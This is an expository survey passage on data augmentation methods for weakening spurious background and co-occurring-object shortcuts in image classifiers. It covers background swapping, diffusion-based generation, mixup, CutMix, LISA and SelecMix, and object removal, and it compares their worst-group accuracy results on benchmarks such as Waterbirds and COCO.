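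In Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3%, equal to their own run of DFR, which needs group labels for the images it retrains on. On MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed with furniture and other objects, it rose from 61.3% to 78.3%, although the test backgrounds did not occur in training. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender, worst-group accuracy reached 81.9%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO. They attribute the weaker result to the hair's volume and waviness, which also correlate with its colour in a way that exchanging backgrounds cannot change.

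An attribution map shows what the network uses, which may be the object or the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network gave a higher average score to bird pixels than to background pixels, though the background can still dominate the answer because it usually has many more pixels. On Dominoes, a set of images that join a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, the network concentrated on the digit, which was the shortcut. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues therefore train one version with the original masks and one with the masks inverted, and keep whichever does better on the worst group of the validation data.

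Choosing the wrong masks lowers the score sharply. On Waterbirds validation images, the original masks gave 88.4% and the inverted ones 22.6%, while on Dominoes the original masks gave 19.6% and the inverted ones 89.2%. The method thus replaces masks with a group-labeled validation set that contains mismatched examples. If the validation data paired every bird with its usual background, a classifier of backgrounds would also score well, and we could not tell from the comparison which version had learned to recognize the birds.

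## Can a generative model supply the missing contexts?

Background replacement can only use scenery from available photographs, so it can't put a duck in snow if none of them shows snow. An image generator can, because its own training data included snow. Most of the methods below use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a written description. These models can draw a new picture, redraw an existing one, or fill in only the region around an object.

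### From captions to edited pictures

Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) built a full pipeline of this kind, called ALIA, in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*. A captioning model describes every training image, and GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings that don't mention the class, such as "standing on a tree stump in the woods". An image editor then redraws the training images to match these settings.

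Two filters remove failed edits. CLIP discards pictures that no longer seem to show a bird. The other filter uses a classifier $f$ trained on the unedited images, with a threshold $t_y$ for each class equal to the classifier's average confidence in the correct label. It drops an edited image $x'$ with predicted class $\hat y$ if

$$\text{confidence}(f(x'), \hat y) \ge t_{\hat y}.$$

A confident correct answer suggests that the edit changed too little, and a confident wrong answer that it turned the object into something else.

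The filter can remove useful images when the classifier relies on a contextual shortcut. Dunlap and colleagues tested ALIA on 1,139 Waterbirds images in which every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. A classifier that had learned only the background would confidently classify a well-drawn landbird on a lake as a waterbird, and the filter would then remove the kind of image the training set lacks. In practice, filtering raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 70.2% to 71.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

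In the same experiment, Dunlap and colleagues added equal numbers of images from each source. ALIA beat both images generated from text alone and conventional augmentation by about 7 points, but real photos of the mismatched pairings did better than ALIA. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that ALIA remains far behind the best methods on this dataset. ALIA uses the same backgrounds for both classes, so some of the images it generates are more waterbirds on lakes.

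Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024) report less favourable results for ALIA in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*. On a balanced Waterbirds test set, ALIA scored 69.6%, below the 73.7% for RandAugment, which applies random colour and geometric changes without considering context. After fixing a bug in their code, Dunlap and colleagues also found that conventional augmentation beat ALIA on ordinary bird photographs. Chakraborty and colleagues' own method, ConBias, counts how often each object or setting occurs with each class and generates only the under-represented combinations. It scored 77.9% on the Waterbirds test set, so which pictures are generated seems to matter a great deal.

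### Finding the suspect context by removing it

Counting shows which settings accompany a class, but not which of them the classifier uses. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023), in *ASPIRE*, test the classifier directly:

1. Train a classifier normally and sample some of the training images it gets right.
2. Caption each image, and have GPT-4 list the background and every object other than the labelled one. For "A man with two dogs and a sled in the snow", with the label "dog sled", it lists the man, the dogs and the snow. It also proposes a contrasting background, such as desert.
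3. Erase one listed object at a time, or switch the background, and run the classifier again. If the answer becomes wrong, record whatever the edit removed as a suspected shortcut.
4. Keep the three most frequent suspects for each class.
5. Fine-tune the generator Stable Diffusion on the edited images that lack those cues, and use it to draw new ones.
6. Retrain the classifier on the original and generated images together.

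Step 5 is worth including, because training on the edited images alone gave an average worst-group accuracy of 65.8% across the datasets, compared with 71.8% for the full procedure.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo Dogs | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4% | 43.4% | 42.3% | 12.6% |
| With unguided generated images | 71.8% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 10.7% |
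| With ASPIRE | 78.7% | 50.5% | 51.6% | 50.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Group DRO with ASPIRE | 92.8% | 90.1% | 78.7% | 67.4% |

SpuCo Dogs pairs small dogs with indoor scenes and big dogs with outdoor ones. Hard ImageNet consists of 15 ImageNet classes, each with several shortcuts. ASPIRE improves ordinary training on all four datasets, but Group DRO without generated images does better on each. Combining the two adds 1 to 3 points.

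The jump on Hard ImageNet is difficult to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues built a test set in which half the images lack the usual cues, and they report an average accuracy of 96.5%. A model that misclassified half of the images without those cues could average at most 75%. Either the worst group is a single class, with 25 test images that lack the cues, or the average gives more weight to ordinary images.

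When an edit leads to a confident wrong answer, ASPIRE treats the removed item as a shortcut, while ALIA treats the edit as a failure. Either can be right. If erasing the dogs also erases part of the sled, the classifier may fail because the sled is incomplete, not because it relied on the dogs. ASPIRE's frequency count gives some protection against this mistake, since accidental damage is less likely to involve the same object repeatedly. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a separate teacher, either a person or another model, to evaluate the counterfactual images, so nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand.

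*DDB* (Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) keeps the background and redraws the object, so that a landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest. It discards the result unless the original classifier's confidence in "landbird" drops below its usual level and the redrawn region contributes enough to the new label. This filter has the same weakness as ALIA's, because a classifier that relies only on the forest will still predict "landbird", and the image will be discarded however good the new waterbird is.

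### Training on matched views

All these methods add the generated pictures to the training set as labelled examples. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav argued in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (July 2026) that a network trained this way can keep encoding the background. They train the network to represent an object in the same way whatever the background.

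Yadav and colleagues' pipeline finds and outlines the object, and the diffusion model FLUX.1-Fill then generates four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a misty lake, mountains and a forest. The researchers wrote these prompts themselves, so the method assumes that someone already knows which context is suspect. They paste the original bird back over the result with a slightly shrunken, blurred mask, and drop any picture in which a detector no longer finds a bird. This check apparently removed nothing on Waterbirds, since 4,756 originals produced exactly 19,024 variants, four for each. It would not catch a second bird in the background, or a lake where the prompt described mountains.

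For each of $B$ birds, the first training stage draws two of the four variants. The network turns each of the $2B$ pictures into a list of numbers $z$, and the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2B}\sum_{m=1}^{2B} -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_m, z_{p(m)})/\tau)}{\sum_{n \neq m}\exp(\text{sim}(z_m, z_n)/\tau)},$$

where $p(m)$ is the other picture of the same bird, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is 0.2. The loss is low when a picture resembles its partner more than it resembles anything else in the batch.

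Suppose a batch shows a duck and a sparrow, each once on a lake and once in a forest. If the network matches pictures by bird, the duck on the lake might have a similarity of 0.9 to the duck in the forest and 0.5 to both sparrow pictures. The lake duck's term in the loss is then 0.24. If the network matches pictures by background instead, the lake duck's similarity might be 0.9 to the sparrow on the lake and 0.5 to the other two pictures, which raises the term to 2.24.

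This stage discourages the network from encoding the background, but it uses no class labels, so it doesn't indicate which features of the bird matter. The two views also contain the same bird pixels in the same pose, so the network might match them by outline alone. A second stage therefore trains the network to classify, first with equal weight on all groups and then with Group DRO, while changing the early layers only slowly.

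| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ (foxes and wolves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Parast and colleagues | 88.4% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The new method comes first on all three datasets, but its lead on Waterbirds and NICO++ is 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Its lead on MetaShift is 3.4 points, or seven to nine test images. The NICO++ subset hardly tests for a shortcut, because its training set shows both foxes and wolves in all four settings, in fairly similar proportions. It mostly measures how well a model performs in new conditions (autumn scenes and dim light).

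Yadav and colleagues also trained on the generated Waterbirds images without the matched-view stage and got 89.6% accuracy. That supports their case for matched views, but it is lower than the 91.6% they list for Group DRO without any generated images. Using the same learning rate for all layers had an even larger effect, reducing accuracy to 85.8%.

### What the extra cost buys over pasting

In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generate the birds as well as the scenery. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion separately on each Waterbirds group, generate 5,000 images per group and keep the 75% that best match the label and the group's real images. They train a classifier on these images, then train only its last layer on real photographs. The best variant reached 89.3% accuracy on the worst group, 3 points below Yadav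 and colleagues' method, which keeps the original birds. Group DRO reached 91.4% without generated images, so neither study gives strong evidence for generation over reweighting on the standard dataset.

Generation is much more useful when mismatched examples are almost absent. In Basu and colleagues' experiments, Group DRO fell to 23.5% when 99.9% of the training images showed the usual pairing, while their best generative variant reached 84.2%. But pasting works there too. Roder and Schweighofer used it to reach 92.2% without any mismatched examples.

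None of these studies trained the same network on equal numbers of pasted and generated images, so the 8-point difference can't be attributed to the images alone. Waterbirds was also made by pasting, so a generator's seamless edges and new scenery have little chance to help on it. MetaShift is a fairer test because it consists of real photographs. On MetaShift, Yadav and colleagues' method slightly outperforms Decompose-and-Compose, which recombines pieces of existing images, but the two methods are also trained differently.

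The best result for generated settings comes from wildlife cameras. Dunlap and colleagues trained a classifier on seven categories, six of them animals, and tested it at two new locations. ALIA raised accuracy from 67.5% to 84.9%, a larger gain than from adding the same number of real photographs from other new locations. However, its descriptions of the settings came from empty frames taken at the test locations. Animals could have been pasted directly onto such frames, but Dunlap and colleagues didn't try this.

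Generation takes considerably more computation than pasting. Dunlap and colleagues needed two hours to make two edits of each of their 1,139 Waterbirds images. Yadav and colleagues ran 20 denoising steps for each of their variants, at about a million pixels each. Pasting needs one infilled background per training image and can reuse it in any number of combinations. The extra computation makes most sense when no available photograph shows the required setting.

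### Altered objects and repeated correlations

Editors that redraw the whole picture can damage the object. The first one that Dunlap and colleagues tried on Waterbirds badly distorted or removed the birds, so they switched to InstructPix2Pix. On the wildlife pictures, however, InstructPix2Pix often gave the images an airbrushed look or erased most of their content, and accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 84.9% for the first editor. Filling in only the background largely avoids this problem, as long as the mask covers the whole object.

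A generator can also reproduce the correlation it is supposed to break, because it too learned from photographs. Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often drew water when they asked for a waterbird on land, even with explicit instructions. Ghosh and colleagues found that a prompt for a dog sled without a dog often produced a dog anyway. In the "unguided" row of the ASPIRE results table, training with a method by Azizi and colleagues that generates pictures similar to the existing ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 2 to 7 points.

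*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) measured the effect under controlled conditions, using portraits in which smiling correlates with gender. Training on real portraits alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.9%. Training first on generated portraits without the correlation and then on real ones raised it to 82.3%. When the generated portraits repeated the correlation, accuracy reached only 69.6%, less than half the gain.

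### Generated images as a new shortcut

Generated pictures contain faint traces that a network can detect. If some combinations of class and context consist mostly of generated pictures, those traces help predict the label. Suppose someone balances Waterbirds by generating pictures until all four groups have 3,498 images:

| | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Share of waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, land | 56 | 3,498 | 1.6% |
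| Real, water | 1,057 | 184 | 85.2% |
| Generated, land | 3,442 | 0 | 100% |
| Generated, water | 2,441 | 3,314 | 42.4% |

The background alone no longer predicts the type of bird, because half the birds on each background are waterbirds. But a network that can also distinguish real images from generated ones can classify 81% of the images correctly without using any features of the bird.

Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding images can't remove this problem. If the real data link context to label, the label will depend on the combination of context and source no matter what images are added, because the original link remains among the real images.

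Their remedy is to train on balanced generated images first and then on real images. They compared this with two ways of mixing the sources, using the same number of generated images, on a dataset of dogs and birds with correlations of 95% or more. Worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for training in two stages, 59.5% for filling up the small groups with generated images, 48.9% for adding a balanced generated set to the real images, and 30.6% for real images alone. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the mixed-source networks highlighted generator errors in some pictures, such as a dog's paw with three toes.

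The new shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Training on real images first and generated ones second also keeps the sources apart, yet it scored only 59.6%, about the same as the better mixture. Finishing on real images evidently helps in itself, perhaps because the test images are real. Dunlap and colleagues saw a related effect when they added ALIA's edits to about 5,000 bird photographs. Accuracy rose over the first 1,000 edits and then declined. With pictures generated from text alone, it began to fall almost immediately, and they suspect the network was fitting quirks of the generated images.

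Finishing training on real images is risky because they still contain the original correlation. When Basu and colleagues ran the two-stage method on CelebA with a 99.9% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 22.8%, below the 31.7% of ordinary training. Their own version, which also started from unmodified Stable Diffusion pictures but retrained only the last layer on real images, reached 77.1%. Background swapping needs no second stage because it trains only on composites, so traces of editing occur in all classes and contexts.

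## Do mixup and CutMix break the link?

Mixup and CutMix build a new training example from two existing ones. They need neither masks nor an image generator, so they require far fewer resources than replacing or generating backgrounds. When the examples are paired at random, these methods generally don't weaken the link between object and context, even though they combine parts of different scenes in one picture.

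### The two formulas

Mixup blends two whole pictures like a double exposure. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, defined it for two random training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ as

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j.$$

Each original label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. A mixed label of 70% "cow" and 30% "camel" trains the network to divide its confidence in that proportion. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and with a small $\alpha$, most mixed pictures are close to one of the originals. Mixing is meant to make the network's output change gradually between examples, which discourages memorisation. On ImageNet, mixup lowered the error of a ResNet-50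 from 23.6% to 22.1%, and Zhang and colleagues also found that it made networks harder to attack.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into the same position in another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, wrote it as

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\,y_B,$$

where $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the picture, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area, and the label is divided by area too. In their ImageNet experiments, CutMix lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 23.7% to 21.4%, while mixup lowered it to 22.6%.

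These gains don't show whether the networks relied less on context, because objects appear in much the same settings in ImageNet's test photographs as in its training photographs.

### Why the shortcut survives mixing

Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. Mixup blends a waterbird on a lake with a landbird in a forest, using $\lambda = 0.7$. The resulting scenery is 70% lake and 30% forest, and the label is 70% "waterbird" and 30% "landbird". A network can predict this label exactly by ignoring both birds and estimating how much of the scenery is lake. The same is true for every other pair and weight.

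A partial correlation survives as well. Let $b$ be 1 for a water background and 0 for land, and let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. If the two pictures are independent random draws, then after mixup

$$\text{Cov}(\tilde b, \tilde y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\big]\,\text{Cov}(b, y),$$

and the variances of $\tilde b$ and $\tilde y$ shrink by the same factor. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the factor cancels. In the Waterbirds training set the correlation between background and label is 0.87 both before and after mixing. For the same reason, a linear model fitted by least squares learns the same rule with mixup as without it. Deep networks are not linear, so mixup could still push them towards the bird or towards the background, and it takes an experiment to find out which.

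CutMix can also teach the shortcut directly. If the rectangle from the forest picture contains only trees, the label is still 30% "landbird", with only the trees as evidence for it. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) illustrates this problem with a patch that contains no part of the dog it is supposed to represent. Suppose each picture has one small bird, equally likely to be anywhere in the frame. A rectangle covering 30% of the frame misses the landbird 70% of the time and hides the waterbird 30% of the time. Both happen in 21% of the mixed pictures, leaving no bird in them. The true share is probably lower, since photographers tend to put the bird near the middle and make it large.

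Some evidence favours CutMix. Yun and colleagues designed it to make networks use the whole object instead of its most distinctive part. On bird photographs, it improved localisation by 5.4 points in networks that weren't trained on the birds' positions. But the birds were in their natural surroundings, so the result doesn't show whether a network would rely on the bird or the background if the two indicated different classes.

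### Choosing the pairs

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, proposed mixing only pairs that weaken the correlation. Their method, LISA, switches at random between two rules:

- **Same label, different context.** A waterbird on a lake is mixed with a waterbird in a forest. The scenery changes, but the label stays 100% "waterbird".
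- **Same context, different label.** A waterbird on a lake is mixed with a landbird on a lake. The label becomes 70% to 30% while the scenery remains water, so only the birds can account for the change.

For each batch, the algorithm draws examples in the usual way, picks a rule, and mixes each example with a random partner that satisfies the rule. This requires a context label for every training image.

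Choosing partners in this way changes how often each group appears, even before any mixing takes place. With the group sizes of Waterbirds, the shares are:

| Share of the pictures drawn | Random pairs | Same label, different context | Same context, different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.6% | 37.1% |
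| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.6% | 12.9% |

Under either rule alone, the proportion of waterbirds is the same on both backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label. Using each rule half the time creates a slight link in the opposite direction, with waterbirds making up 32% of the pictures on water and 39% of those on land. The 56 pictures of waterbirds on land make up 37.1% of what the same-context rule draws, about 32 times their normal share.

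In 2022, Yao and colleagues reported these results:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| Mixup, random pairs | 56.2% | 46.4% | 3.1% |
| Mixup within each group | 68.0% | 58.3% | 24.0% |
| Extra weight on small groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| Mixup, random pairs, with extra weight | 85.6% | 88.0% | 71.8% |
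| Group DRO | 90.6% | 87.2% | 68.6% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 73.3% |

Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two colours, and the colour matches the class in 80% of training images. Random mixup produced little or no improvement in worst-group accuracy on any of the three datasets, and lowered it by 7.5 points on Waterbirds.

Upweighting small groups accounts for most of LISA's gain over ordinary training. On Waterbirds, upweighting alone reached 88.0%, only 1.2 points below LISA. Mixing seems more useful on the other two datasets, where adding random mixup to upweighting gained 5 to 6 points and LISA scored another 1 to 2 points higher.

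Yao and colleagues also measured how much a network's output scores for one type of bird differed between the two backgrounds. The divergence was 1.89 after ordinary training, 2.91 after random mixup and 0.13 after LISA. So random mixup made the network more dependent on the background on this dataset, although it lowered the same measure on the three other datasets they checked.

LISA also performed best on five datasets whose test data came from new sources, including pathology slides from another hospital. On MetaShift, which tests cats and dogs on unfamiliar backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 54.2% with LISA, 52.1% with ordinary training and 51.3% with random mixup. Random mixup was better than LISA on data without a spurious correlation. This fits Zhang and colleagues' early observation that mixing only pictures with the same label did not bring mixup's usual gains in ordinary accuracy.

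### Mixing or resampling?

If the selection rules already make the background uninformative, the mixing may be unnecessary. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, tested this by selecting pairs with the same rules but not mixing them. They put both pictures of each pair into the batch, then dropped half of the pictures at random to keep the batch size constant. Any improvement over ordinary training must come from the changed proportions.

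On Waterbirds, averaged over nine runs, the best form of selective mixup did no better than drawing all four groups equally often. Teney and colleagues conclude that its gain on this dataset comes entirely from resampling. Random mixup again did worse than ordinary training.

Mixing did help on some of their other data. One task was to classify yearbook portraits as male or female, with training and test portraits from different periods. Mixing only portraits of the same class improved accuracy, even though it leaves the class proportions unchanged. Combining same-class mixing with balanced classes gave the best result.

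In the yearbook data, the test portraits were more evenly divided between the classes than the training portraits, which favours any method that balances the training data. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods, the methods that had helped before lowered accuracy. Worst-group accuracy inherently favours balancing because every group counts equally, however rare. But a classifier in use may face data no more balanced than its training set.

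### Without exceptions there are no useful pairs

LISA cannot work on Waterbirds without the minority groups, because it would have to pair a waterbird on water with either a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and the training set has neither. *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that every such pair contains at least one example that already breaks the correlation. If two waterbirds have different backgrounds, one of them is on land, and if a waterbird and a landbird share a background, one of them is outside its usual setting.

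The same requirement appears in the mathematical guarantee for LISA. Yao and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on data drawn from four bell-shaped clouds, one for each combination of label and context. If the spurious correlation is strong enough, they prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training and random mixup, up to a term of order

$$\frac{p \log n}{n} + \frac{p}{\alpha n},$$

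where $p$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of examples and $\alpha$ the share of each rare combination. The product $\alpha n$ is the number of examples in each rare group, so the guarantee loses all force as that number approaches zero. It offers little assurance even on the full Waterbirds set, where a ResNet-50 describes each picture by 2,048 features and the smallest group has 56 pictures.

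SelecMix is meant for data with very few exceptions and no context labels. It trains a helper network to rely on whatever features are easiest to learn, on the assumption that these are the spurious ones. For each picture in a batch, it then uses the helper network to find either the least similar picture with the same label or the most similar picture with a different label. The selected picture is likely to be an exception, so it gets at least half the weight in the mixture, and the mixture takes its label from that picture. For example, a mixture of 30% common landbird in a forest and 70% rare waterbird in a forest would be labeled 100% "waterbird".

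Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix on digits whose colour usually matches the class. When 0.5% of the training images were exceptions, SelecMix raised accuracy from 35.7% with ordinary training to 70.5%, and with 5% exceptions it raised accuracy from 82.1% to 91.6%. On small photographs where each class had its own kind of image corruption, accuracy with 0.5% exceptions rose from 23.3% to 38.1%. SelecMix was therefore much more accurate than ordinary training when exceptions were rare, but its accuracy still depended heavily on how many there were. These shortcuts were colours and corruptions, so the results may not carry over to scenery.

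Eligible pairs can also exist without being useful. In the many-to-many version of Spawrious, LISA could mix two bulldogs from different backgrounds without needing an exception. But bulldogs share both backgrounds with the same other breed, so a model could still use the background to rule out the remaining two breeds, and that rule fails at test time.

### Adding mixup, CutMix and colour changes together

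In their 2026 comparison, Roder and Schweighofer also trained networks with mixup, CutMix and colour jitter, which randomly alters a picture's colours. They applied all three together, on top of the usual cropping and flipping.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | With all three added |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with minority groups | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Waterbirds, without minority groups | 33.4% | 15.9% |
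| Spawrious, one-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 31.6% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 11.3% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 25.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 50.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 28.5% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 19.6% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 2.1% |

On Waterbirds without minority groups, worst-group accuracy fell by more than half, far more than the variation between runs. The drop was even larger on the hardest many-to-many task, although results with augmentation varied by about 11 points between runs. On Waterbirds with minority groups present, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, but average accuracy dropped from 93.6% to 87.4%.

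Roder and Schweighofer had expected the augmentations to help. On Waterbirds, validation accuracy was similar with and without them, so the networks had not simply failed to fit the training data. They suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that the augmentations strengthen the network's reliance on the background.

Because they added the three augmentations together, the experiment can't show which one caused the harm. The 2022 and 2023 tests of mixup alone suggest that it contributed, but those networks had minority groups to learn from. Colour jitter may also have contributed. If it obscures the colour of a dog's coat while the jungle remains easy to recognise, the object becomes harder to learn than its context. Bell and colleagues found that making the birds harder to learn strengthened the effect of the background.

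The harm also depends on the network. When Roder and Schweighofer replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, the augmentations changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.1% to 66.0% with minority groups and from 21.4% to 19.4% without those groups. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

### Mixing guided by saliency or masks

Several methods try to avoid CutMix's empty patches by using a saliency map, which scores each part of a picture by how much it stands out or matters to the prediction. SaliencyMix selects an informative patch this way, and PuzzleMix rearranges patches from both pictures. The mixed label then matches the picture better. But a rectangle around a landbird also includes some of the forest behind it, so object and context still move together.

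*S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) mixes a picture with parts of itself. The method cuts out patches with half and a quarter of the picture's height and width, and keeps those with enough salient area. It blends a faint fractal pattern into each patch, rotates the salient parts and blurs the rest. It then enlarges the patches to full size and averages them into the original. Because no other photograph is involved, the label stays the same, but the picture also gains no new context, so a waterbird on water remains on water. The full training procedure alternates this method with mixup, CutMix and a variant that pastes in a shrunken picture.

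The method does well in ordinary tests. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored 78.5% with it, compared with 76.8% without mixing, 77.2% with CutMix, 77.1% with SaliencyMix and 77.5% with PuzzleMix. On small photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, the method scored 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for the best earlier method tested. In both tests the objects keep their usual settings, so a network that relies on context could have made the same gains.

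Masks can break the link if they separate the object from its background and the label depends only on the object, as in *Decompose-and-Compose*. *BackMix* (2025), as Roder and Schweighofer describe it, uses the network's own activations to estimate where the object is, then pastes patches of background from one picture into another.

*BackMix* reports tests on Waterbirds at several strengths of correlation, but the task was to detect unfamiliar inputs, including scenes of land and water without birds. These scenes test for the shortcut because a network that relies on water would confidently classify an empty lake as a waterbird. Detection improved markedly on them, but a network that learns to reject an empty lake can still misclassify a landbird in front of a lake, which is the error that worst-group accuracy measures.

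## What if the misleading context is another object, or there are several shortcuts?

The misleading context can be a single object instead of a whole scene. In photographs, a computer mouse is usually beside a keyboard, and skis are usually on somebody's feet. A network trained on such photographs can rely on the keyboard to detect the mouse, or on the person to detect the skis. It may then miss skis leaning against a wall, or wrongly detect a mouse on a desk that has only a keyboard.

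Replacing the background removes a companion object only if the mask covers the labelled object and nothing else. If the companion stays in the image, it predicts the label as well as before. A loose mask around a pair of skis, for example, also includes the skier's legs. Many tasks also label several objects in one picture, so all of them count as foreground and move to the new background together. In semantic segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel, the road, the sidewalk and the car are all labelled, which leaves hardly any background to replace.

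### Removing one object at a time

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed co-occurring objects from photographs. They cut out one object along its annotated outline, and a separate network filled the hole with plausible texture. They left objects covering more than 30% of the picture in place, because the network would have had to generate too much of the image.

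They first used the edited pictures as a test. Suppose a photograph shows a keyboard and a monitor. A keyboard classifier should give a higher score to the version without the monitor than to the version without the keyboard. For each class $c$, Shetty and colleagues count how often this fails:

$$V^{\min}(c) = \text{share of images } I \text{ containing } c \text{ with } \min_{j \neq c} S_c(I - j) < S_c(I - c),$$

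where $S_c(I-j)$ is the classifier's score for $c$ after the removal of object $j$. They trained a classifier on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object, and it failed this test in 34% of cases. In one picture, its keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard gone and 1.99 with the monitors gone. The failure rate for "mouse" was 95%, even though the classifier was good at finding mice in ordinary test pictures.

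Shetty and colleagues then trained a classifier on both original and edited pictures. In each edited picture, they removed one random object and its label but kept the other labels. A picture of a desk therefore keeps the label "keyboard" when the monitor is removed, but loses it when the keyboard is removed. A second version also penalized the classifier whenever it failed the test above. The first three rows below give mean average precision, which is 1 when, for every object, the classifier ranks all pictures containing it above all pictures without it.

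| | Ordinary training | Random removal | Removal with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All COCO test images | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Images with one object only | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| UnRel (photographs of unusual combinations) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Failures on edited images | 34% | 32% | 25% |

The gains on real photographs are modest. The penalty version fails least often on edited images but gains less than random removal does on real ones, possibly because the same infilling network produced the training and test edits. A classifier could therefore learn to treat traces of infilling as a sign that an object is gone. Real photographs contain no such traces, so the rise from 0.62 to 0.65 is better evidence than the lower failure rate.

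The sidewalk in the article's title comes from its segmentation experiments, in which removing a car from an image noticeably changed the accuracy of the sidewalk's outline in 22% of cases. Training on images with objects removed reduced this to 14%. On 149 unedited photographs without cars, the overlap between predicted and true sidewalk (their shared area divided by their combined area) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On 258 photographs with cars, it fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65.

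The choice of which objects to remove also matters. Choosing them uniformly at random lowered the average overlap across all classes from 0.377 to 0.320, because the segmentation data include beds, sofas and mountains, which leave holes that are hard to fill in convincingly. The best version reached 0.385 by mostly removing classes that the network already segmented well and penalising the network for still predicting the removed class where the object had been.

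Some of the dependencies that Shetty and colleagues found are harmless. Removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot half the time, often to "trash can", but an empty pot does look like a trash can.

### Using the companion only when it is present

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, wanted a network to recognise skis without a skier and still benefit from the skier when one is present. Their COCO training images include 2,209 with skis and a person, and 29 with skis and no person. To find such pairs automatically, they divided the network's average confidence in a category when a companion is present by its average confidence when the companion is absent. They then worked on the 20 categories with the highest ratios.

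The most direct change to the data is to delete the images that show both the object and its companion. This raised mean average precision from 24.5% to 28.4% on test images without the companion, but lowered it from 66.2% to 28.7% on images with it, presumably because the 29 remaining pictures of skis are too few to learn what skis look like. Keeping all the images and giving those without the companion ten times the weight worked better, with 30.4% on test images without the companion and 60.8% on images with it.

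Their own method changes the network's training and leaves the images alone. It splits the features that feed the last layer into two halves:

$$\hat y = W_o^{\top} x_o + W_s^{\top} x_s.$$

For most images, both halves learn as usual. When skis appear without a person, the method replaces $x_s$ with its recent average and leaves $W_s$ unchanged, so only the first half can learn from that image. These images also get extra weight. At test time the network uses both halves. The method scored 28.8% without the companion and 66.0% with it, so it improved results without the companion about as much as deletion did, with almost no loss when the companion was present.

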